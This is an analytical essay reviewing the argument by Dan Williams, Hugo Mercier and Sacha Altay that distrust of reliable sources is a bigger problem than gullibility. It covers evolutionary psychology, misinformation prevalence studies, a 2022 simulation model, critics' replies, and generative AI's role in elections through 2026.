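# Dan Williams, Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay on distrust as a bigger problem than gullibility

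## What do Williams, Mercier and Altay claim?

Misinformation is false or misleading content. It became a major public concern after 2016, when the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Many academics, journalists and policymakers blamed online falsehoods for both results. The World Health Organization later warned of an "infodemic". By 2024, respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, ahead of war, as Rob Wiblin noted when he interviewed Hugo Mercier for 80,000 Hours.

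Dan Williams, Mercier and Sacha Altay think this alarm is largely misplaced. Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex, Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, and Altay studies misinformation at the University of Zurich. In *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, Williams describes the reaction since 2016 as a panic driven by the idea that false content infects a healthy public. Most of the psychology behind their argument comes from Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

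Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Humans could not have come to depend on communication unless listeners could tell useful messages from harmful ones. They therefore evolved ways of checking what others tell them.
2. The checks favor what a person already believes. A message that clashes with those beliefs gets through only with a good argument or a trusted source behind it.
3. Errors therefore lean towards rejection. People turn down true claims more often than they accept false ones.
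4. When false beliefs do spread, the main cause is demand for them, which grows out of intuition, group loyalty and distrust of institutions. Skilled persuasion matters much less.

They conclude that distrust of reliable sources is a bigger problem than gullibility. This doesn't follow from the third premise alone, which is about the number of errors, not their harm. One false belief could do more damage than many missed truths, so the argument also needs evidence about how much harm each kind of error does.

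### Open vigilance

Mercier calls the checking "open vigilance". He acknowledges that this is a new label for epistemic vigilance, the set of mental mechanisms that he, Sperber, Clément and colleagues had proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance*.

The evolutionary argument, which Mercier traces to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague, is that communication lasts only if both sender and receiver gain from it on average. If senders regularly exploited receivers, receivers would evolve to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight. Communication therefore needs some guarantee of honesty. Certain gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, and the dogs can rely on the display because a sick or old gazelle could not do it. A fetus has no comparable way to prove how much food it needs, so mother and fetus both pour out hormones in a tug-of-war over resources, and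 no information gets across even though their interests largely overlap.

In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an article drawn from the book, Mercier compares the evolution of human communication to the diet of omnivores. He prefers this comparison to the common picture of an arms race, in which gullible ancestors slowly added defenses. Koalas eat one kind of leaf, while rats and humans will try almost anything and therefore have to be far more careful about what they eat. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, ignore even a pointing finger, so Mercier infers that humans started out closed to most messages and became more open and more vigilant at the same time.

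Mercier expects a tired or distracted person to become stubborn, whereas the arms-race view implies that she would become credulous. As evidence, he cites the American prisoners whom Chinese and Korean captors tried to convert during the Korean War. Of about 4,400 captives, 23 chose to go to China, and Mercier thinks that even they mostly feared a court-martial at home.

In his account, a listener first compares a message with what she already believes, so she immediately rejects a report of an elephant in her backyard. A good argument can persuade her to accept a message that conflicts with her beliefs. In laboratory studies, people abandon confident wrong answers to logic puzzles once someone shows them the correct reasoning. She may also accept such a message because she trusts the speaker. That trust depends on competence, or whether the speaker knows the subject, and on goodwill, or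 whether the speaker would gain by misleading her. Goodwill can vary with the situation, since a brother who is honest at home has reason to bluff at poker.

Mercier argues that such a system errs towards rejection partly because the harm from trusting is easier to see than the harm from refusing to trust. Someone who refuses to lend a neighbor a drill still has the drill, and the future favors he has lost are hard to picture. He also learns nothing about the neighbor by refusing. Harkness (2020), reviewing the book, highlights experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, who found that the most trusting participants were also the best judges of whom to trust.

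Mass communication makes the bias stronger. People who see a stranger's poster cannot question its maker and often suspect an ulterior motive, so they judge the message by whether it fits what they already think. That protects them from propaganda but also leads them to reject true claims that sound wrong, such as that a healthy baby should receive an injection derived from a disease. Mercier adds that people who believe vaccine myths or tales of election fraud have usually heard the correct version and rejected it. This is true but proves less than he suggests, since these people have also accepted a false claim.

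A common objection is that these mechanisms evolved for small groups whose members knew each other. Szegőfi and Heintz, in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, reply that societies have built institutions to do much of the checking. A good newspaper vets hundreds of sources, so its readers only have to judge the newspaper. This works as long as readers trust the right outlets, which is why Williams, Mercier and Altay worry so much about distrust.

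### Egocentric discounting

The best experimental support for the third premise comes from egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than equally good advice from others. Altay's example is the distance from Paris to London. Suppose one person guesses 300 kilometers and then learns that someone equally well informed guessed 400. The sensible second guess is the average, 350. Mercier reports that people typically move about a third of the way, which gives 333. Researchers call the size of this shift, divided by the gap between the two guesses, the "weight of advice". Here it is 33/100, or 0.33, whereas averaging would give 0.5.

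Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed 40 experiments of this kind. Participants answered a factual question, such as the height of Mount Everest, then saw someone else's answer and could revise their own. In all 40, the weight of advice fell below 0.5 in at least one condition. Across five types of task, the reviewers found at least 45 studies in which people underused information from others, and at most five that showed the opposite bias or none. In one experiment, participants chose between two options, one of which paid more on average, and could see what others had chosen for free. Of the 55 participants, 20 never looked, although following this information would have improved their decisions.

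The typical participant loses little accuracy by moving only a third of the way toward the other guess, at least in the simple case where both guesses are unbiased and their errors are independent and equally large. Averaging the two would halve the expected squared error, while moving a third of the way cuts it by 44 percent, because (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The serious losses fall on people like the 20 who never looked. Morin and colleagues also suggest that advice may be more useful in a laboratory, where nobody has a reason to lie, than in ordinary life. Their review shows that people tend to underuse honest advice, but it does not measure how they respond to a politician or a newspaper.

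### False beliefs without gullibility

If people are so hard to persuade, the three need an explanation other than gullibility for flat-earthers and conspiracy theorists. Mercier distinguishes between intuitive and reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them. For example, Mercier plans his evening around being told that his wife will be home. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little effect on what they do. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, whereas people who say that the CIA staged the September 11 attacks tell anyone who will listen and show no fear of the CIA. People may even benefit from holding such a belief, because it can win them status or prove their loyalty to a group. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021)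 concludes that accepting such a belief is a much less serious failure of judgment than it looks.

Wiblin suggested that this might be a bait-and-switch. Mercier partly agreed. He said people check a belief less carefully when holding it does them no harm, and that a false belief shared by many can have dramatic consequences for society. Wiblin later gave nuclear power as an example, and Mercier agreed. Fear of radiation does an individual voter almost no harm, but Mercier thinks it plausibly helped to close reactors in Germany, and he cites studies that attribute thousands of deaths to the coal plants that ran in their place.

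Altay argues that people's attitudes to vaccination come before their beliefs about it. Many people feel uneasy about vaccination, and when a doctor asks why they refuse, they give whatever justification is available in their culture. In support, Mercier notes that people have opposed vaccination since it began in Britain, but their stated reasons keep changing, from the fear that smallpox vaccine would turn people into cows to the later claim about autism. If so, correcting one of these beliefs would not remove the unease.

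In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), Williams argues that people need reasons that look like evidence before they can believe what suits them. When many people want the same conclusion, such as that their party deserves power, others compete to supply these reasons in return for money, attention and status. The reasons can be true, as when a partisan newspaper accurately reports the other side's scandals, and a story that readers recognize as false is useless to them. Williams cites a study in which partisans accepted a fact-checker's correction but supported their candidate's party as much as before. He presents the theory as speculative and calls for more empirical work.

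The three conclude from these accounts that misinformation is often a symptom. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) grant that it affects the form false beliefs take, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but deny that this makes it the cause of vaccine refusal. They trace both to polarization and widespread mistrust. They were answering Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), who rejected the arguments for playing down the problem in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs both ways and that indirect effects count too.

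Williams's own article partly supports the critics. He writes that partisan falsehoods find an audience only among people who distrust fact-checkers, universities and scientists, and that right-wing media in the United States contributed to this distrust. If so, media content helps create the distrust that he, Mercier and Altay treat as the deeper problem.

### What counts as misinformation

Williams and Altay discussed their views with Williams's co-host Henry Shevlin on the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast on January 23, 2026. Williams said, in summary, that people rely too heavily on their own intuitions and experience and are too mistrustful of what others tell them. Altay fully agreed.

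Altay and Williams differ over how to define misinformation. Altay counts either stories that fact-checkers have found false or everything from sources that raters judge unreliable, and on both measures misinformation makes up a few percent of the news people see. He expects the share to stay about the same under a broader definition, because the total amount of content would grow too, though he calls this an empirical question. Williams thinks a broader definition would make a large difference, because an outlet can mislead its audience with true stories alone, for example by reporting every rare death that follows a vaccination. He argues that a definition that covers such selection and framing includes much of what establishment media and social scientists produce, and becomes useless for analysis. He would leave disputes about slanted coverage to democratic argument, since he doubts that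 researchers can measure such bias objectively.

Altay conceded part of this. If framing alone counted as misinformation, he said, theories in physics would count too. But he thinks source ratings catch outlets with an extreme and systematic slant. He worries more about the occasional errors of trusted outlets such as the BBC, which reach far more people.

This disagreement affects their shared conclusion. If respected institutions mislead by choosing which facts to present as often as Williams believes, some distrust of them is reasonable, and it is harder to say which sources people should trust more.

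### The strongest objections

Some psychologists hold that people believe by default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and told them a moment later whether each was true. On some trials, participants also had to press a button when they heard a tone. This distraction made them more likely to remember statements as true, including those labeled false. Gilbert concluded that people accept whatever they understand and need effort to reject it afterwards. Mercier replies that people have no background knowledge about a ghoren and no use for learning that it is not a jug. But when statements clash with what people know ("soft soap is edible"), or would be informative if false ("John is a liberal"), people's first reaction is to reject or doubt them.

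That reply does not cover all the evidence. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, direct the objection at both Mercier and Williams, and cite a later study by Gilbert's group in which distracted participants read a police report. Details labeled as false still changed the prison sentences they recommended, even though it plainly matters whether such details are true. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, even "The Earth is a perfect square". Giving an absurd sentence a higher rating falls well short of believing it, but the effect does suggest that plausibility checks sometimes fail. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people can screen claims and do so fiercely when their cherished beliefs are under attack. The dispute is over what happens when people are not on guard, and on that point their evidence is better than Mercier's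 prisoners of war, who had every reason to be on guard.

Mercier argues that quack medicine, which looks like a plain case of credulity, begins with a demand for treatment. About a third of the world's cultures practiced bloodletting, most without having heard of the Greek physicians who wrote theories to justify it. Sick people want to do something, and since most illnesses pass, whatever they did seems to have worked. He admits he has no great explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France, though he notes that most Western users still take conventional medicine when they need it.

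Mercier has less to say about scams. Most day traders lose money, but he thinks they resemble gamblers, who don't need anyone to persuade them. Multilevel marketing is harder for him to explain, because recruiters persuade friends to join schemes in which only the first few percent can profit. He guessed that many sellers enjoy the work and lose little, but said he did not know the data. These schemes exploit trust in the goodwill of someone familiar, which is the same cue people are supposed to rely on under open vigilance.

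Mercier acknowledges another weakness, which is that people often fail to notice when several informants got their story from one source, and so count a single opinion many times. The same caution applies to the agreement among the three, because Altay says that much of his view comes from Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, and Williams recommended Mercier's book in Nautilus' *What is misinformation doing to us*.

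### What they do not claim

All three think that other people shape our views. Williams said on the podcast that others' testimony influences everyone massively, through upbringing, social circles and the sources they trust. He and Altay reject the narrower idea that people absorb whatever they come across. Altay observed that even people who distrust the BBC believe it when it reports that the Queen has died, and that most people who get vaccinated do so because they trust their doctors and institutions. Altay does not oppose content moderation, and he and Mercier agree with their critics that misinformation should not be ignored. Altay thinks people update their beliefs well enough to get along in the world, but he does not credit them with a special talent for finding the truth.

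## Does rejecting reliable sources do more harm than believing false ones?

The answer depends partly on how often people come across each kind of news. If reliable news is far more common than misinformation, even a modest tendency to reject it produces many more errors than believing misinformation does.

### How much misinformation people see

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, collected the main estimates of how much of the news people consume online is misinformation. The estimates were 0.7 to 6 percent in the United States, 4 to 5 percent in France, about 1 percent in Germany and 0.1 percent in the United Kingdom. Most of these studies rated sources rather than stories. They counted everything from outlets that regularly publish fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news, including accurate weather reports, and missed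 false stories in respected newspapers.

The often-quoted estimate that misinformation makes up 0.15 percent of media use in the United States counts all media, including entertainment. News is about 14 percent of that use, according to Altay, Berriche and Acerbi in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, so the same amount of misinformation is roughly 1 percent of news. People also consume misinformation unevenly, which averages don't show. In a French study by Cordonier and Brest, 61 percent of participants visited no unreliable source in 30 days.

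People who reach unreliable sites through a search engine were often looking for them. Indicator's *Prevalence and characteristics of misinformation* describes a study in which unreliable sites appeared on about 1 percent of results pages, compared with 27 to 41 percent for reliable sites. The unreliable sites were at least 20 times more likely to appear when users searched for them by name.

These counts leave out personal posts, group chats and memes, and researchers have barely studied misinformation on television, where many people get their news. The counts also come mostly from the United States and Europe. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025) warns against drawing global conclusions from online studies in a few wealthy countries, and Acerbi, Altay and Mercier accept that misinformation may be more common in the global south.

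### The 2022 simulation

Acerbi and colleagues used these estimates to compare two goals: reducing belief in misinformation and increasing belief in reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people, most of whom saw little news while a few saw a great deal. In the model, c is the share of news that is misinformation, T is the acceptance rate for reliable news and F is the acceptance rate for misinformation. The score is the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted:

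score = (1 − c)T − cF

With their starting values of c = 5%, T = 60% and F = 30%, the score is 57 − 1.5 = 55.5 out of a maximum of 100. If nobody believed misinformation, the score would rise to 57. Raising T by one percentage point would achieve almost two-thirds of that gain, bringing the score to 56.45.

Ending all belief in misinformation adds cF to the score, and raising T by some amount ΔT adds (1 − c)ΔT. The two gains are equal when

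ΔT = cF / (1 − c)

| Misinformation share (c) | Belief in misinformation (F) | Break-even rise in T, from the formula | Rise given by Acerbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.6 points | about 1 point |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7 points | about 4 points |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3 points | about 3 points |

The published figures somewhat favor the paper's argument, probably because the simulation draws each person's acceptance rate from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, cut off at zero. Setting the center of that curve to zero leaves only its upper half, so the simulated people still believe about 8 percent of the misinformation they see. With that correction, the formula gives 1.2, 4.2 and 2.5 points, close to the published numbers. The paper also states that raising T by one point helps more than eliminating belief in misinformation whenever c is between 1 and 5 percent,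 but by the exact formula this is true only up to about 3 percent. The direction of the result is still right, because raising T by a few points helps as much as eliminating belief in misinformation.

Acerbi and colleagues also tried two less favorable versions. In one, accepting misinformation made people reject more reliable news. Even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the opposite effect, a small rise in T did more good than ending belief in misinformation. In the other, accepting misinformation brought more of it into circulation. Misinformation became common only when this effect was about 100 times as strong as the equivalent effect for reliable news.

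The acceptance rates are a weaker part of the model. In an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, the three explain that the rates come from experiments in which researchers hand-picked the headlines, some of them old. Godel and colleagues avoided this by using popular stories from low-quality sources within 72 hours of publication, and their participants accepted 57 percent of true news and 37 percent of false news. Participants in such experiments also judge headlines they did not choose. In daily life people tend to pick outlets they trust, so the real acceptance rate for reliable information, T, may be well above 60 percent. Even if it were 90 percent, rejecting true information would lower the score by 9.5 points, while accepting misinformation would lower it by 1.5.

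The model compares hypothetical improvements and doesn't measure which is easier to achieve. A campaign that can lower F but cannot change T is still worth running.

### The cost of each error

The score counts a rejected truth and an accepted falsehood as equally harmful. At the starting values, people lose 38 points by rejecting reliable news (95% × 40%) and 1.5 points by believing misinformation. The average accepted falsehood would have to do about 25 times as much harm as the average rejected truth for the total harm to be equal.

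That ratio is large but not absurd. Much reliable news is about sports results, celebrities and distant events, and people lose almost nothing by doubting it, whereas believing a false claim about a cancer treatment can kill them.

Acerbi and colleagues offer two reasons to think that believing misinformation is not so much worse than rejecting reliable information. They argue first that for every piece of misinformation, there could be a piece of reliable information that counters it. On this argument, if believing that a vaccine is poisonous does great harm, believing the accurate report that it is safe does equally great good.

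This helps their case less than it seems to. Suppose believing a false item does 20 times the harm of rejecting an ordinary true one, and each false item has exactly one accurate counterpart with a benefit of the same size. At c = 5%, the counterparts make up another 5 percent of the news, and the remaining 90 percent is ordinary. The break-even rise in T is then (0.05 × 20 × 0.30) / (0.90 + 0.05 × 20), or about 16 points instead of 1.6. The rise is still this large because the counterparts' importance doesn't make the ordinary news any more valuable to believe.

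Their second reason is that most misinformation seems to have little effect. Altay and colleagues add that people mainly consume misinformation they already agree with, and that attitudes predict behavior only weakly. A review from outside this group, *(Why) is misinformation a problem?* (2023), also found no established causal link from false beliefs to behavior. But this weakens the case against distrust too, because if beliefs about the news rarely change what people do, disbelieving a true story should rarely matter either.

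The two errors are also hard to separate in the cases that matter most. A mother who refuses a measles vaccine because she thinks it causes autism has both accepted a falsehood and rejected her doctor's advice. Counting beliefs cannot show which error led to her decision.

### Skepticism towards true news

The best evidence on how people judge individual stories comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 67 earlier articles. In those articles, 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of 2,167 news items. Nearly nine in ten participants were in the United States or Europe.

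Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. True news was rated higher in 298 of 303 results. But people erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60, which is 0.40 too low, and false news averaged 0.36, which is 0.36 too high. The weighted estimate of this lean towards skepticism across studies was 0.32 standard deviations, which is small. Among participants with individual data, 59 percent leaned towards skepticism and 35 percent towards credulity.

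Political news fits Mercier's account of open vigilance well. People were clearly too skeptical of headlines that favored the other side (0.58 standard deviations). They appeared slightly too credulous about headlines that favored their own side, but that result could be due to chance. They told true from false about equally well in both cases.

Whether people lean towards skepticism or credulity overall depends heavily on which false stories researchers choose. Most experiments used stories that fact-checkers had already exposed, which may be unusually easy to spot. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had participants and fact-checkers judge them soon afterwards. The 10,170 US participants in these studies were worse at telling true from false, and they erred towards credulity. Pfänder and Altay accept that the skeptical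 lean probably depends on which false stories are chosen.

The meta-analysis is therefore much better evidence that people can recognize blatant falsehoods than that they generally err towards rejection. Pfänder and Altay also argue that even if people were equally likely to reject a true story and to believe a false one, they would still make the first error far more often, because they see so much more true news.

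### Side effects of fighting misinformation

If rejecting true information is the larger problem, warnings about misinformation could do harm by making people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Researchers tested this in 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw posts on a mock Facebook page containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims on a four-point scale. A control group rated the same claims.

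In the United States, nearly all of these posts lowered belief in false claims, but most also lowered belief in true ones. A fact-check that named the politician behind a false claim reduced the ratings of false claims by 0.35 and of true claims by 0.11. If 95 percent of the news is reliable, the total loss of belief in true claims is almost six times the loss of belief in false ones. Most of the posts also lowered belief in true claims in Poland, but they had no clear effects in Hong Kong. The American effects had disappeared a week later, so a single warning does little lasting good or harm.

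*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports the same side effect for cancer news. Advice on spotting false stories made American adults more skeptical of accurate ones too.

The side effect seems to depend on what the advice tells people to do. *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* tested ten tips separately. Tips to look at a post's source improved people's judgments of accuracy, but tips encouraging general skepticism did not. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips encouraging skepticism, trust in reliable news, or a mixture of the two. All three versions helped people tell true news from false. The trust tips increased both acceptance of true news and trust in traditional media. When three-quarters of the news was true, the most realistic proportion they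 tested, the mixture worked best. The tips' effects on true and false news were similar in size, which is evidence against the worry that trust is much harder to build than suspicion.

Critics of Williams, Mercier and Altay argue that not all such training breeds distrust. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at the University of Cambridge, has promoted "inoculation", which teaches people common manipulation techniques before they meet them. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more skeptical overall. In a separate pooled analysis of 30 experiments, however, inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined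 to call news false but no better at judging it. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, June 2025) treated the question as open.

### The rejection of experts

News headlines are a poor guide to the most consequential kind of distrust, which is rejecting experts. Vaccine refusal is the standard example. Few people can check a vaccine's safety for themselves, so accepting one means trusting the people who made, tested and recommended it.

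Williams has proposed that status explains part of the resistance to expert advice. Accepting the advice means conceding that the expert knows better, which can feel humiliating to people who think that educated professionals look down on them. They can keep their self-respect by turning to commentators who praise common sense and treat the experts as fools or frauds. On this account, more information does not help much, and a condescending correction makes things worse. The idea fits the view, which Williams shares with Mercier and Altay, that demand drives false belief. Researchers could test it by checking whether the same advice persuades resentful listeners more when it comes from someone they regard as an equal.

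Distrust can also be reasonable. In July 2018, two children in Samoa died after nurses mistakenly mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* reports that local activists then used the deaths to campaign against vaccination on Facebook, and that coverage fell to 31 percent. A measles outbreak in 2019 killed 83 people in a population of about 200,000, and ended after 95 percent of those eligible had been vaccinated. After the nurses' fatal mistake, the fear of parents who stayed away was understandable, but avoiding the vaccine was far more dangerous than taking it.

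The 2022 model implies a rough test for when trust is justified. Suppose believing a falsehood does w times as much harm as missing a truth. Accepting everything a source says is then better than ignoring it only if fewer than 1/(1 + w) of its claims are false. This means more than half of its claims must be true if the two errors are equally harmful, and more than 95 percent if believing a falsehood is 19 times as harmful. People can therefore have good reason to demand much more accuracy from a doctor than from a sports reporter.

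It also matters whom people trust instead. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of earlier research, found that people who relied on professional news and expert sources were generally less likely to believe health myths, while those who trusted social media and informal authorities were more likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that simply urging people to trust more would be poor advice.

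### The critics' case

The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and van der Linden are among the leading critics of the view that alarm about misinformation is overblown. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, a 2024 comment in *Nature*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues defended the fight against misinformation as urgent when misinformation researchers were under political attack. In a later article, Ecker and colleagues rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. They argue that it makes up a nontrivial part of what people see and can change beliefs, decisions and behavior for the worse.

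The first of these objections is strong because an average can hide concentrated harm. If 40 percent of a person's news is misinformation and they believe 80 percent of it, the break-even formula shows that T would have to rise by 53 points to match the benefit of ending those false beliefs, which is impossible if T starts at 60 percent. For that person, reducing belief in misinformation is more valuable than raising T, even if the opposite is true for the average reader. Altay and Mercier can answer that heavy consumers sought out misinformation because they already distrusted mainstream sources, and would find other reasons for distrust if it vanished. That is plausible for committed opponents of vaccination, but less so for worried parents in Samoa, most of whom had presumably accepted vaccines until the accident.

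The second objection was central to the 2026 exchange, in which Tay and colleagues argued that misinformation can be a symptom of distrust and also deepen it. Altay and Mercier do not deny that misinformation has some effects, so much of the disagreement is about their size. Even the critics are cautious about that. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues' (2025) consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, lists the extent of misinformation's effect on real-world behavior among the significant questions that remain.

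The most awkward evidence for both camps comes from a 2024 study of vaccine content on Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, which CIDRAP covers in *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The researchers surveyed thousands of people to measure how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories affected respondents' intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that appeared on Facebook in the United States between January and March 2021.

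Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced the intention to vaccinate more per view than unflagged links did, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw one such story, a Chicago Tribune report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. These effects are predicted from survey answers rather than vaccination records, but the difference in exposure is so large that moderate errors in the survey would not reverse the comparison.

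The study supports Williams, Mercier and Altay on outright falsehoods, which reached too few people to have much total effect, but it also supports their critics' point that the usual counts miss some harmful content. Jon Roozenbeek, one of Ecker's co-authors, grants in a Pulitzer Center feature that misinformation looks rare if the word covers only fabricated news. The Tribune story falls outside that definition, and Williams's doubts about broader definitions are a reason to leave it out, but leaving it out does not make it less harmful. In the 2022 model, everyone who believed the story counts as a gain because it came from a reliable newspaper, and greater trust in that newspaper could have made the headline more persuasive.

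## Has generative AI made misinformation more dangerous?

Most estimates of how little misinformation people see predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request) could have made those estimates obsolete. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) predicted that generative AI would change little. They responded to fears that it would produce more misinformation, make misinformation more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

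### The 2023 forecast

Simon, Altay and Mercier dispute the fear that anyone can now flood the internet with false stories at almost no cost and drown out true ones. They reply that lies were already cheap to produce and that most go unseen. People have limited attention, and those who want stories about a stolen election can already find plenty. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than supply. On the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast, Altay compared this to a shop that sells more umbrellas when it rains, not when it stocks more of them.

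Shevlin offered a counterexample. A British game meant to prevent radicalization included a purple-haired anti-immigration activist called Amelia. Opponents of immigration adopted her and made huge numbers of AI images of her. Shevlin granted that the demand may have been there already, but thought it would have been hard to meet without AI. Altay replied that most memes are just a picture with some text on it.

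The fear about quality centers on deepfakes, AI-made images, audio or video that can pass for real recordings. The reply is that people judge a recording largely by who shares it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user. People who want to deceive can also more easily use "cheap fakes", such as a real photograph with a false date or place.

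Simon, Altay and Mercier add that AI can improve reliable news too. For the net effect to be harmful, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. This range follows from the 2022 model, in which the two effects cancel out at a ratio of (1 − c)/c, where c is misinformation's share of news. The ratio is 19 if that share is 5 percent and 99 if it is 1 percent. The argument therefore also assumes, like the model, that believing misinformation and rejecting reliable news do equal harm. Simon and Altay later conceded that cheap, realistic content probably helps producers of misinformation more, because news organizations have a reputation to lose. This advantage is still far smaller than a factor of 20.

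Williams, Mercier and Altay argue that AI lowers the cost of writing personalized messages but not of delivering them, and that targeted political advertising has had small effects at best.

### The elections of 2024

Simon and Altay compared these arguments with what happened in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They went country by country through academic studies, fact-checkers' counts, press reports and statements by technology companies, and collected no new data.

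| Place | What researchers or companies counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by one organization | 1.35% |

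Researchers also found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Politicians often used AI openly to make themselves look strong and their opponents weak, and Indian campaigns used it to translate their messages. In the best-known deepfake, an audio clip released two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, the pro-European candidate seemed to be planning electoral fraud. He lost, but Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling explain both the clip's popularity and the result.

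Altay said on the podcast that this was not a systematic review and was "not super reliable". The counts include only the AI content that somebody recognized. Most also give AI's share of misinformation, which is little evidence of how many people saw it or changed their minds. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones, because a mass shift of votes would have shown up, for example in the gap between polls and results. That is reasonable for a large shift, but a fake that moved 1 percent of voters in a close race could easily have gone unnoticed.

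### AI content in 2026

AI became much more common in American campaigning before the midterm elections of November 2026. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 election cycle. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes others with defaced Bibles and a board game containing a "Death to America" card.

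These advertisements get around the limit on attention because a campaign that pays for airtime also buys an audience. The forecast then depends on whether advertising persuades people, and the evidence that it does is weak. In one field experiment that Simon and Altay cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. But those ads were not deepfakes, and a realistic fake might have a larger effect.

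People also combine old and new methods of deception. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) examines an AI-made video that people passed off as footage from early September. It had been online since at least March, so whoever reposted it turned a deepfake into a cheap fake by changing the date. No credible news organization had reported such an attack, and Altay expects people to check for such reports when a stranger posts something dramatic.

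This check offers less protection when viewers trust the person sharing the fake. In November, President Trump shared an AI-generated video of praying troops, and IBTimes UK's *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'* (2026) covers the backlash. Altay had predicted on the podcast that as fakes became harder to spot, people would grow angrier at those who share them. The backlash fits his prediction, but the risk of one did not stop Trump from sharing the video.

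The influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are a harder test. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what the center published was the researchers' own work. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, in which people tend to exaggerate their success.

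*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Iranian operatives invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI found that campaigns that got stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This supports the view that the source matters more than the content. But Simon and Altay also wrote that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, and here it helped unknown people benefit from the reputation of real newspapers.

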